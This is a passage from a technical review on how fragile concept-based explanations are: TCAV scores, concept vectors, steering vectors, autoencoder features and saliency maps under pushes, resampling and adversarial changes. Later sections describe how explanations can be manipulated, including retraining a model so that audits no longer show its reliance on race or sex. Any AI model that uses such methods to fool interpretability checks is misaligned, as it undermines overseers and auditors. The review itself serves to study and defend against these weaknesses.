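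The researchers also pushed along the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which are the differences between rebuilt and real activations. KL typically stayed low at first and then rose in a roughly straight line. It is tempting to read the flat start as evidence that small pushes do nothing, but KL starts flat for any push. If the logits change in straight lines, then for small t

KL ≈ ½ t² × (variance of the logit slopes, weighted by probability)

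In the earlier example, three classes have probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 and slopes of 1, 2 and 0. A step of 0.1 gives a KL of 0.0016 and a step of 1 gives 0.155, about a hundred times as much, but each logit's S stays the same throughout.

### Flat regions around real activations

The distance between late-layer activations before and after a push is more informative. If the network responds linearly, this distance grows from the start in proportion to the size of the push, so a flat stretch can't be an artefact of the measure.

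Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this distance in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts after the first layer and measured the output at 50 points. For one pair of prompts, identical except that one ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

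The researchers call the flat areas stable regions. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Stable regions seem to be much larger than the linear regions described earlier. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once.

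Moving along a line between two prompts removes the first prompt's activation while adding the second's, so the line isn't a concept direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushes that subtract the original activation have a larger effect than pushes that don't. The distance to the jump might therefore differ for a push that only adds a concept.

The pushed activation may also land outside any flat region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from autoencoder features lack the plateaus found around real ones.

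### What a plateau does to a gradient-based score

Suppose a concept raises a token's logit by about 6, but almost all of the rise happens around a step of 10. Suppose also that a slight downward slope of 0.001 runs through the whole push:

h(t) = 6 / (1 + e¹⁰⁻ᵗ) − 0.001t

| Step size t | Change in the logit | S | Vote in the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0007 | Negative |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Positive |
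| 10 | 2.99 | 1.50 | Positive |
| 15 | 5.94 | 0.04 | Positive |
| 20 | 5.98 | −0.0007 | Negative |

The gradient at the starting point gives the wrong sign for the concept's main effect. On a plateau, the sign of S, and therefore the vote, depends on the small slopes that remain. S would also stay close to zero after a short push, so an analyst who checked only its size could call the explanation stable. A finite step, like the one in RCAV, captures most of the rise only if it goes well past 10.

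Real plateaus may be less flat than this, and the problem should be smaller in later layers. When Janiak and colleagues replaced activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after the first, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

### Concept directions in larger models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, directly tested concept directions in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They found plateaus in all six, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma an exception to their pattern.

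They usually turned the activation towards the concept while keeping its length the same, instead of adding a vector. A turn of angle α moves the activation sideways by sin α times its length. The steps of 1% of the average activation length that Nicolson and colleagues used in image classifiers would correspond to turns of about 0.6 degrees. Visible changes in the text came from much larger turns. A 30-degree turn towards poverty, which moves the activation sideways by half its length, made Gemma continue "The other day I met someone who" with "was so poor that he had no money to buy food".

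At every angle, turns towards wealth or gender changed Gemma's late activations more than random turns did for at least 63% of the 30 test prompts.

The researchers also compared single concepts with blends of two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the turns at which each concept alone changes the late activation by a chosen amount, and s the sine of the turn that a blend needs. The blend's proportions are set by an angle φ. They fitted

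(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

A blend needs a larger turn than its parts if p is above 2, but not if p is 2, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. The average p was 2.42 for directions from contrasting texts and 2.28 for autoencoder features, but only 2.03 to 2.05 for the random directions. The results for contrasting texts held in all six models and when the researchers added a vector instead of turning the activation.

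The difference is small in practice. For an even blend of two equally effective concepts, the formula gives s/s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1.06 when p is 2.42, so the blend must go only about 6% further than a single concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the true preference may be stronger, because their directions only approximate the model's own.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for flat regions along the direction from English to Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, defined as the difference between the average activations for English and Chinese Wikipedia articles. They measured how fast the activation a few layers later changes as the earlier activation turns. This speed is related to S but isn't specific to one output. Where it is low, S will usually be small for every token.

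The speed was low around English activations, where the model's most likely next token was usually English. It then rose to a peak and fell again in a second region, where the most likely next token was usually Chinese. This is the flat, steep, flat pattern along an actual concept direction, although this measurement was made with the surrounding text removed.

They then used the pattern to choose a separate step size for each input, aiming for the slowest point of the Chinese region. The table gives the share of 10,000 predictions from each source that were Chinese:

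| Step size | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the averages | 59% | 59% |
| One tuned step for all inputs | 68% | 75% |
| Separate step aimed at the Chinese region | 69% | 78% |
| Best possible step for each input | 79% | 82% |

Using a separate step for each input does only one to three percentage points better than a tuned fixed step. This gain fits the idea that the edge of the region lies at a different distance for each input, but most of the improvement over the untuned step came from tuning the fixed step.

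A longer push doesn't always make the concept's tokens more likely, for the softmax reasons given earlier. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical study, derives how each next-token probability changes with the length of the push, and finds that unrelated tokens start to lose probability while the concept's tokens are still gaining it.

### When the same push has opposite effects

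The studies so far mostly measure how much the output changes, not whether it moves towards the concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured a signed effect for each input, which is closer to a concept score. They used 40 datasets of two-answer questions in which one answer showed a trait such as sycophancy. For each dataset, they computed the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer, then added multiples of it, from −1.5 to 1.5, to the model's activations. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both since superseded.

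At each of seven step sizes, the researchers subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the trait. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. Steerability is much like S for a difference of logits, averaged over a finite range. The share of inputs with a positive slope closely resembles the TCAV score.

For several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, so the push made the trait less likely for those inputs. In some datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative, so the direction mattered for many inputs but in opposite ways. An analyst might miss this and conclude that the direction doesn't matter, because a TCAV-style count would be only a little above 0.5 when almost half of the slopes are negative.

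A concept can have different effects on different questions, so this variation alone doesn't imply fragility. But part of it came from details that shouldn't matter. The slope often depended on whether the answer showing the trait was labelled "A" or "B", or whether it was "Yes" or "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the vectors.

Averages over whole datasets were steadier. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the ranking of datasets by steerability stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The ranking was also similar across the two models, with a correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts. An average can therefore be fairly reproducible even when it predicts results on single inputs poorly.

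*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a steering vector is more likely to work reliably when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the positive and negative activations separate clearly. The first condition resembles RCAV's assumption that a concept shifts every activation in roughly the same way.

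### Small edits and autoencoder features

Autoencoder features also indicate which concepts are present in a text. Like the accuracy of a CAV's classifier, this indication isn't an importance score, but it can still be unstable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested its stability in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* by editing the text instead of pushing the activation.

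In their mildest test, the researchers had another language model make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They compared the most active features before and after the edit in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. On average, only 66 to 73% of the features were the same. But when they tracked a few selected features for each text, none switched on or off.

The overlap measure counts a barely active feature as much as a strong one, so small changes near the cut-off can lower it considerably. But the selected features were those with the highest or lowest activation for the text, which are the least likely to switch. The stability of a typical feature probably lies between these two results.

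Li and colleagues also searched for the single-token changes that would most disrupt the features. These changes altered the overall set of features far more than synonyms did, and could switch off most of the selected features that had been active. But linear classifiers trained on the models' activations still recognised the general topic or sentiment of the edited texts, and the share of texts they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the autoencoder, although the search targeted the autoencoder's features, not the classifiers.

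## Scores that change with the examples behind the concept vector

Most of the pushes described so far followed a fixed vector. But an analyst has to estimate the vector for a concept like "striped" from a few dozen example pictures, and different examples give a different vector. The network and its predictions stay the same, so if the score changes with the examples, the explanation is fragile.

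### A hundred vectors for one concept

Martin measured how much the TCAV score varies in Inception v3. He used one set of 50 striped pictures and ten sets of 50 random photographs. For each random set he trained ten CAVs, each on a different two-thirds of the pictures, and scored "striped" for zebras with every CAV. Then he repeated this with other ways of estimating the vector. The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 100 scores in each case:

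| Estimation method | Mean, mixed6 | SD, mixed6 | Mean, mixed9 | SD, mixed9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, as in the original code | 0.83 | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 such machines | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 0.166 |
| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.56 | 0.085 |
| Difference of means, 500 negative examples | 0.87 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.042 |

With the original method at mixed9, an analyst could easily get a score of 0.2 on one attempt and 0.8 on the next. Most of this variation came from the choice of random photographs.

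Some of the variation did not come from the pictures. The original code trains the support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which makes random choices and, under the default settings, can stop before it converges. Two runs on identical pictures can therefore produce noticeably different vectors. Averaging 100 runs removed about two-thirds of the variance at mixed9. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that the random starting point hardly mattered when they fitted logistic regression in a small network for tabular data, so the problem may be specific to this solver and its settings.

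The steadier scores make stripes look less important. At mixed9 they settle at 0.56, the same as the average Martin found for random CAVs at that layer. At mixed6 stripes score 0.87, well above the random average of 0.51.

### Why a few dozen pictures are not enough

Each of these CAVs came from about 67 training pictures, and each picture's activation at mixed9 has 131,072 numbers. With so many more dimensions than pictures, countless flat boundaries will usually separate the two groups perfectly. The CAV's direction therefore depends on the method used to fit the classifier as well as on the examples.

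The difference of means leaves no such choice, but each average still has a sampling error. The error in any one of the numbers is small, yet there are a great many of them. *Concept activation vectors* derives the covariance of this vector. Adding up the variances of all its numbers gives the expected squared length of the error:

E² = r₊²/n₊ + r₋²/n₋

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of concept and negative examples, and r₊² and r₋² are the average squared distances of the two groups' activations from their own means. If the true means lie a distance D apart, the angle θ between two vectors from separate draws is roughly given by

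cos θ ≈ D² / (D² + E²)

At mixed8, Martin measured an average distance from the mean of 75.3 for striped pictures and 107.5 for random ones. He doesn't report D, so the table below assumes that it is 30:

| Concept examples | Negative examples | Error length E | Angle between two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 23 | 51° |
| 34 | 335 | 14 | 35° |
| 34 | Unlimited | 13 | 32° |
| 335 | 335 | 7 | 19° |

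More negative examples help a lot at first, but after that the striped pictures' own sampling error dominates. Schnoor and colleagues make the general point that as the number of negative examples grows without limit, the covariance of the vector shrinks only to the part that comes from the concept examples. This limit is awkward because concept pictures are harder to collect than random photographs. Martin's experiments understate the sampling error because all his CAVs used striped pictures from the same set of 50. Two analysts who each collected their own striped pictures would probably disagree more.

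Turning the concept vector by 51 degrees need not change the TCAV score much, because most of a random turn is perpendicular to any one picture's gradient. The score becomes unstable when many gradients are nearly perpendicular to the vector, especially if they are similar to each other, because their dot products with the vector then change sign together.

The scores vary more in deeper layers, probably because fewer non-linear operations remain to make the gradients differ. For zebras, the standard deviation of the scores of random CAVs rose from 0.07 at mixed4 to 0.21 at mixed8 and 0.50 at mixed10, which is about the maximum for a number between 0 and 1. "Striped" still scored 1.00 for zebras every time at mixed10. But scores for "grassland", which Martin tested for lions, had a standard deviation of 0.32 at that layer with the original method, and still 0.26 with the difference of means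 and 500 negative examples.

### Removing and adding concept pictures

Martin also removed each of the 34 striped training pictures in turn and re-estimated the concept vector at mixed6. The difference-of-means vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.999 in most cases, and its TCAV score hardly changed either. The support vector machine's boundary depends only on the pictures closest to it, here 20 of the 34. Removing one of those 20 could shift the score, while removing any of the other 14 changed nothing.

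Martin then removed 10, 20 or 30 of the 34 pictures at random, 50 times each, at mixed8. Even with only four striped pictures left, the scores stayed in a fairly narrow range for both logistic regression and the difference of means. The vectors changed much more. Their similarity to the original fell as low as about 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees, but this large turn flipped few signs. For "grassland" and lions, the similarity fell to about 0.6 and the scores varied more. Martin attributes this to grassland scenes differing more from one another than striped textures do. The grassland scenes' average distance from their mean was 98.8, closer to the 107.5 of random photographs than to the 75.3 of stripes.

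In a third test, at mixed6, he added 10 or 50 random photographs to the striped training set, as if a careless analyst had mislabelled them. Again the difference of means changed least. There is a simple reason for this. If a share ρ of the "striped" set consists of random photographs, the expected difference between the averages is

(1 − ρ)m⁺ + ρm⁻ − m⁻ = (1 − ρ)(m⁺ − m⁻)

The vector gets shorter but on average keeps its direction. With 34 striped pictures and 50 random ones, ρ is 0.6, so the vector has only 40% of its original length. The sampling error doesn't shrink with it, so it matters much more. The scores drifted towards the random average, as expected.

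A single well-chosen picture can matter more than several random ones. Martin found a zebra photograph with stripes only in the centre, which the classifier at mixed9 had labelled as not striped. After he added it to the striped examples, the support vector machine labelled 136 of 150 zebra pictures as striped instead of 44, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. He presents this as a way for analysts to fine-tune a concept, but they could equally use it to get a different score. It works only because this classifier is so sensitive to outliers.

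Later papers can make these results sound broader than they are. *ConEx*, the method for concept-based saliency maps mentioned earlier, cites the thesis for robustness "to perturbations", which in the thesis means robustness to changes in the examples. Martin also pushed activations, but he didn't test whether this changed the TCAV score. His tests of how the score responds to removing pictures and adding random ones covered only mixed6 and mixed8, where the scores had already varied far less than at mixed9.

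### Pattern-CAV and the choice of estimator

Methods that give steady scores can still disagree with each other. Martin's appendix gives these scores for "grassland" and lions at mixed9, each from 25 CAVs:

| Estimation method | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, original code | 0.62 | 0.210 |
| Support vector machine, deterministic solver | 0.81 | 0.116 |
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.120 |
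| Difference of means | 0.84 | 0.072 |
| Difference of means, 500 negative examples | 0.82 | 0.035 |

An analyst using logistic regression would report that grassland mostly lowers the lion output, while one using the difference of means would report that it mostly raises it. Averaging over more draws wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the two methods estimate different directions.

Pattern-CAV, introduced in *Navigating Neural Space*, is based on an explanation of why this happens. A classifier is trained to use the combination of numbers that best predicts the label, which can include numbers that are unrelated to the concept but help cancel noise. The same paper attributed the wrong sign on "wing" in pictures of artificial birds to noisy CAVs.

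Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the amount of stripes plus the picture's brightness, and the second is the brightness alone. A classifier can find stripes perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding stripes changes only the first number, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). If the zebra logit has the gradient (0.5, 1), the true direction gives S = 0.5, while the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, gives −0.35. This last score is negative because moving along the classifier's direction also darkens the picture, which lowers the logit more than the added stripes raise it.

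Pattern-CAV reverses the regression by predicting each number in the activation from the label, and the slopes form the vector. In the example, brightness is unrelated to the label, so its slope is zero and the vector is (1, 0). With two groups of examples, the slopes are proportional to the differences between the group averages. Pattern-CAV is therefore the difference of means that Martin tested in 2019, as Schnoor and colleagues note. The *FastCAV* vector also differs from the Pattern-CAV vector only in length, so both give the same TCAV scores.

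Strong regularization, a penalty on large weights, also moves a classifier's vector toward the difference of means. *Concept activation vectors* shows that the vector from ridge regression approaches this difference as the penalty grows, provided that both groups are the same size. This may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau got steadier CAVs from logistic regression when they increased the penalty.

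Pattern-CAV, as a difference of means, is less affected than the classifier by noise unrelated to the label, but more affected by anything that differs systematically between the two sets of pictures. If the striped pictures happen to be brighter than the random ones, brightness gets a positive slope and becomes part of the "striped" vector. The classifier in the example would have ignored brightness.

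### Finding fins and tails with fifty random seeds

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) studied instability through image retrieval. They trained a CAV for "fins", sorted test pictures by how strongly they matched it, and measured recall, the share of tiger shark and great white shark pictures that the CAV retrieved. They did the same with "tail" and "fur" for two classes of cat. They used VGG16, retrained on 20 ImageNet classes, and repeated each test with 50 random seeds.

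| Concept | Ordinary CAV, mean recall | SD | Modified CAV, mean recall | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18% | 11.1 | 77% | 3.4 |
| Tail | 52% | 20.9 | 81% | 6.4 |
| Fur | 43% | 10.6 | 56% | 4.0 |

For "tail", the ordinary CAV retrieved between 18% and 86% of the cats, depending on the seed. These are recall rates, not TCAV scores, so they show that the vector is unreliable but not how much a concept's measured importance would change.

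The modified CAV differs in two ways. Soni and colleagues first alter every example slightly so that the network classifies it more confidently, which moves the two groups further apart. They then train ten linear classifiers on different negative examples and average the resulting vectors. (A third variant also makes the negative activations perpendicular to the concept activations. It did slightly better on fins and worse on the other two concepts.)

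Without a test of plain CAVs averaged in the same way, it is hard to tell which change helped. Averaging ten independent results would divide their standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2, giving 3.5 for fins, 6.6 for tail and 3.3 for fur, which are very close to the values in the table. The comparison is rough because recall for an averaged vector isn't the same as average recall, but averaging might explain most of the gain in stability. This simple account can't be quite right, though, because Soni and colleagues also report that averaging 100 vectors instead of ten brought no further improvement.

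Their baseline may also be unusually weak, because the published algorithm uses random tensors as negative examples instead of random photographs. A classifier can separate shark pictures from noise without learning anything about fins.

### More negative examples and the limits of counting

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, while the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. They attribute this levelling off largely to pictures with S near zero. They tested images, text, tabular data and models that combine images with text. For each N between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs on separate random draws and repeated the procedure ten times.

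They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variances, where b is the part that more examples don't remove. These curves show how much the levelling-off matters. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for texture concepts in ResNet-50, and for groups of adjectives in a classifier of film reviews built on the language model BERT:

| Network and layer | Estimation method | SD, N = 10 | SD, N = 300 | SD, unlimited N |
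|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Difference of means | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The remaining variation is too small to worry most analysts for the images, but for the film reviews it is large with one method and close to zero with the other. The largest variation came from support vector machines. In a network that predicts income, the standard deviation of the score for "female" stayed at about 0.27 regardless of the number of examples.

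So inputs with S near zero may not be the whole explanation. With support vector machines, the vector itself doesn't stabilize in these experiments. At layer2 of ResNet-50, its fitted variance fell only from 0.79 to 0.50 between N = 10 and N = 300, whereas for the difference of means it fell from 0.73 to 0.03. A score can hardly become stable while its vector is still changing. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the 1/N decline as common to all the methods they tested, but the curve for support vector machines supports that description only weakly.

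They advise analysts who need a stable vector, for example to steer a model, to use the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the examples into several modest sets, computing a score from each, and averaging the results. Averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s, even if the variance of a single score has levelled off.

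### Soft votes instead of split samples

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split. If an analyst has 900 examples and divides them into nine sets of 100, each of the nine vectors is much noisier than one vector from all 900. They therefore use all the examples for a single vector, and replace each picture's all-or-nothing vote by a more general form of the soft vote introduced earlier:

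vote = Φ(αS)

α-TCAV is named after the number α, which sets how steeply the vote rises from 0 to 1. A very large α gives the ordinary vote, and an α near zero makes every vote about one half. Some papers also use alpha for the step size of a push, which is a different quantity.

The best α depends on how uncertain S is, which varies between pictures. The method therefore divides each picture's S by its standard deviation τ across re-estimated CAVs, and the vote becomes Φ(κS/τ), with one steepness κ for the whole class. Schnoor and colleagues recommend either κ = 1, which makes the vote the probability that the concept's true effect on that picture is positive, assuming all effects were equally plausible beforehand, or κ = 1/√(s − 1), which gives the vote the same expected value as the average over s split samples.

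For the difference of means, an analyst can estimate τ without training any more vectors. Take the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activation of every concept and negative example. Then

τ² = (variance over concept examples)/n₊ + (variance over negative examples)/n₋

if v is left at its original length, and S/τ is the familiar t statistic for whether the two groups differ along the gradient. An ordinary TCAV vote keeps only the sign of that statistic.

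The formulas in *α-TCAV* make it possible to compare the options for 900 examples. Let μ be the true value of S for one picture, and let σ/√N be the standard deviation of its estimate from N examples. The table gives the mean of the vote over repeated draws, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Use of the 900 examples | Neutral picture, μ/σ = 0 | Weak positive effect, μ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
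| One vector, ordinary vote | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Nine vectors, ordinary votes averaged | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
| One vector, soft vote with κ = 1/√8 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.84 ± 0.08 |
| One vector, soft vote with κ = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |

Splitting helps a great deal when the picture is neutral, but when the concept has a real effect, it makes the vote noisier and pulls it towards one half. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, and whether splitting helps for a given class depends on how many of its pictures are close to neutral. The soft vote with κ = 1/√8 has the same average as splitting and a smaller spread in both columns, with about a third less variance for a neutral picture. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the soft vote never has a larger variance than splitting, for single pictures or for whole classes, if S follows a normal distribution and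 the analyst knows τ exactly.

A test of the method on photographs of birds used ten attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 examples, with the examples redrawn 250 times for each setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied most, and the soft vote that matches splitting varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most would gain little from soft votes.

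The bird experiments also show a limit of the soft vote, which accounts for how the vector varies from sample to sample but not for examples that represent the wrong thing in every sample. As a reference, Schnoor and colleagues estimated each attribute's direction from a large set of pictures in two ways. One pooled all the pictures, and the other compared pictures with and without the attribute within each species, then averaged over species. The share of positive S values sometimes differed considerably between the two, because an attribute is more common in some species than in others, so the pooled vector partly encodes the species.

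### Deliberate manipulation

The choice of concept examples can change a score accidentally or deliberately. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge showed that small, targeted changes to these examples can make an irrelevant concept look important for a class, or an important one look irrelevant.

An attacker can exploit the negative examples in a similar way, as *Concept activation vectors* shows with the attack mentioned earlier. The paper demonstrates the attack once, in a single layer of ResNet-18 on three classes of small images, and presents it as a worst case. It doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed with other networks or concepts.

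In both cases the network doesn't change, so testing its predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. An auditor would need to see the example pictures. Because the changes to them may be too small to notice, the auditor can also collect a new set and recompute the score. If a company wants to show that its model ignores a person's sex, for example, a score based only on examples the company chose is weak evidence.

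## Small input changes that redraw saliency maps

Researchers first worried about fragile explanations when studying saliency maps. By 2014 they knew that an attacker could change a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. In 2017 several groups found that an explanation can change even when the answer doesn't. One group added the same constant to every input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it out. The rest of the network computed the same thing as before, but some kinds of saliency map changed.

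Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for invisible changes to single images that produce a very different saliency map without changing the predicted class. They call an interpretation fragile if such a change exists. They measured how much the explanation changed, whereas most of the experiments that pushed along concept vectors measured how much the output changed.

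### Random and chosen changes to 512 pictures

The researchers tested three kinds of map. The simple gradient takes the size of the logit's slope for each pixel. Integrated gradients averages that slope along a straight line from a reference picture x⁰ to the actual picture x, then multiplies by how far the pixel has moved:

importance of pixel i = | (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × average of ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ along the line |

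DeepLIFT also compares the picture with a reference, but passes the difference in the logit back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron gets a share that depends on how much its activation differs from the reference. The researchers scaled every map to a total of one, so a map that only became stronger or weaker overall would count as unchanged.

They tested SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, and a network of their own on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. Each pixel value could change by at most ε, which went up to 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

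Random changes moved every pixel value up or down by ε. To find more damaging changes, an algorithm altered the picture in 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map fastest. One version reduced the importance of the pixels that had the most. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved importance into a region the attacker picked. From the pictures that kept their original predicted class, the algorithm then selected the one whose map had changed most.

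Ghorbani and colleagues compared the maps before and after each change by the rank correlation of all pixels and by the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels. With random changes of size 8, the average overlap was below 30% for all three methods. A standard 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Random changes therefore replaced most of the top pixels, but the overlap was still much higher than chance.

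The overlap measure exaggerates the effect of the random changes, because it counts a bright spot that moves by one pixel as a complete loss. The overall shape of the maps didn't change substantially. The deliberately chosen changes did far more damage on both measures and visibly moved the maps. After one such change to a picture of a trailer truck, all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck, although the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

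The researchers found similar fragility in influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training pictures that mattered most. Across 200 test pictures of roses and sunflowers, a chosen change of size 8 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training pictures in the top five. Random changes had a much smaller effect.

### Why a map can turn while the class stays put

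A gradient map lists first derivatives, so second derivatives determine how fast it changes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit over all pairs of pixel values, a small change δ to the picture changes the gradient by

∇hₖ(x + δ) − ∇hₖ(x) ≈ Hδ

The attacker looks for a δ that makes Hδ large and leaves the logit almost where it was.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the gap between random and chosen changes with a single neuron whose output is g(w · x), where g is a curved function. A change δ alters every entry of the neuron's gradient by the same relative amount, (w · δ) g″/g′. If w has length one and is spread evenly over d pixel values, changing each value by ±ε at random makes the size of w · δ about ε. Matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight makes it ε√d. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, with three colours per pixel, so the chosen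 change alters the gradient about 388 times as much. This fits their finding that the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to attack.

But one neuron can't redraw a map. Its gradient always points along w, so the map stays the same once the researchers scale it to a total of one, and the change that affects the gradient most also affects the output most. Two competing neurons or pathways are enough to separate the two effects. Take an invented network that sees two pixels and outputs the brighter one:

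h(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

| Picture | Output | Simple gradient | Integrated gradients, from black |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) |

Each pixel changes by 0.01 and the output doesn't change, yet all the importance moves from one pixel to the other. Each map correctly describes the slopes at its own picture. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their results and attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the methods that draw the maps.

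*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes this geometry for large networks. All the pictures that produce the same output form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient at any picture is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, and the saliency map changes as the gradient changes direction where the surface bends. In the two-pixel example, the surface for an output of 0.51 is a line with a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51), and the two pictures lie on opposite sides of the corner.

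If n is the gradient scaled to length one, and p and q are two nearby pictures on the surface, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area and d is the distance measured along the surface. A network with ReLU has flat pieces joined by sharp corners, so λ has no upper limit and the bound says nothing. The distance along a crumpled surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two pictures, so pictures that look identical may be far apart in the sense that matters here.

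Their experiments show that an attacker can make a picture's map resemble a chosen image. They altered a picture of a dog until its map closely matched the map of a cat picture, while the dog picture looked the same. They altered another picture so that its map spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. They tested 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods on VGG16. Every picture kept its predicted class, and the vector of all class probabilities moved by a median of about 0.001. Keeping all the probabilities nearly constant is a stricter condition than Ghorbani and colleagues' requirement that the top class stay the same. Similar attacks worked on three other networks.

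These attacks need full access to the network and hundreds of optimisation steps per picture. They show what can happen when someone wants to mislead, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens by accident. The random changes are a better guide to that.

### Changing the network instead of the picture

A model's owner can also make its saliency maps misleading by retraining the network, without changing the pictures. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this with three image classifiers by continuing to train them on ImageNet with an added loss term that rewarded misleading maps. Some of the retrained networks produced maps that highlighted the edge of the frame whatever the picture showed. Others swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck".

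Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 2%, or by about 1% if an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among the network's top five. The misleading maps also appeared on pictures not used in training, and retraining the network to make one explanation method's maps misleading often did the same to other methods' maps. An attack on pixels, by comparison, must be computed anew for every picture.

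Heo and colleagues are mainly concerned about audits. They trained a network to predict income, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining, these features no longer appeared important, and accuracy barely changed. A regulator who saw only the retrained network would have no earlier map to compare with the new one. However, retraining changes the weights, so part of the change in the map could be real. Similar accuracy suggests that the network still relies on the same features but doesn't prove it, because other features may carry much of the same information.

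A theoretical reason for so much freedom is that real pictures fill only a thin sheet of pixel space, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that anyone can extend a function defined on such a sheet to the whole space and freely choose its slopes in the directions that leave the sheet. Two networks can therefore agree on every real picture and still have very different gradients, because most of the gradient's entries describe changes that no real picture would undergo.

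### The defences of 2019

The first defences are now mostly of historical interest because researchers tested them on networks that later designs have replaced, but newer methods still build on the same ideas.

SmoothGrad, a 2017 method, adds random noise to a picture many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel gives average maps of about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53) for the two pictures. The importance no longer jumps from one pixel to the other, but the order of the pixels still flips, so the smoothed map is just as unstable as the original by a rank-based measure.

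Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead. For the purpose of drawing the map, they replace each ReLU by a function called softplus, which rounds off the corner:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

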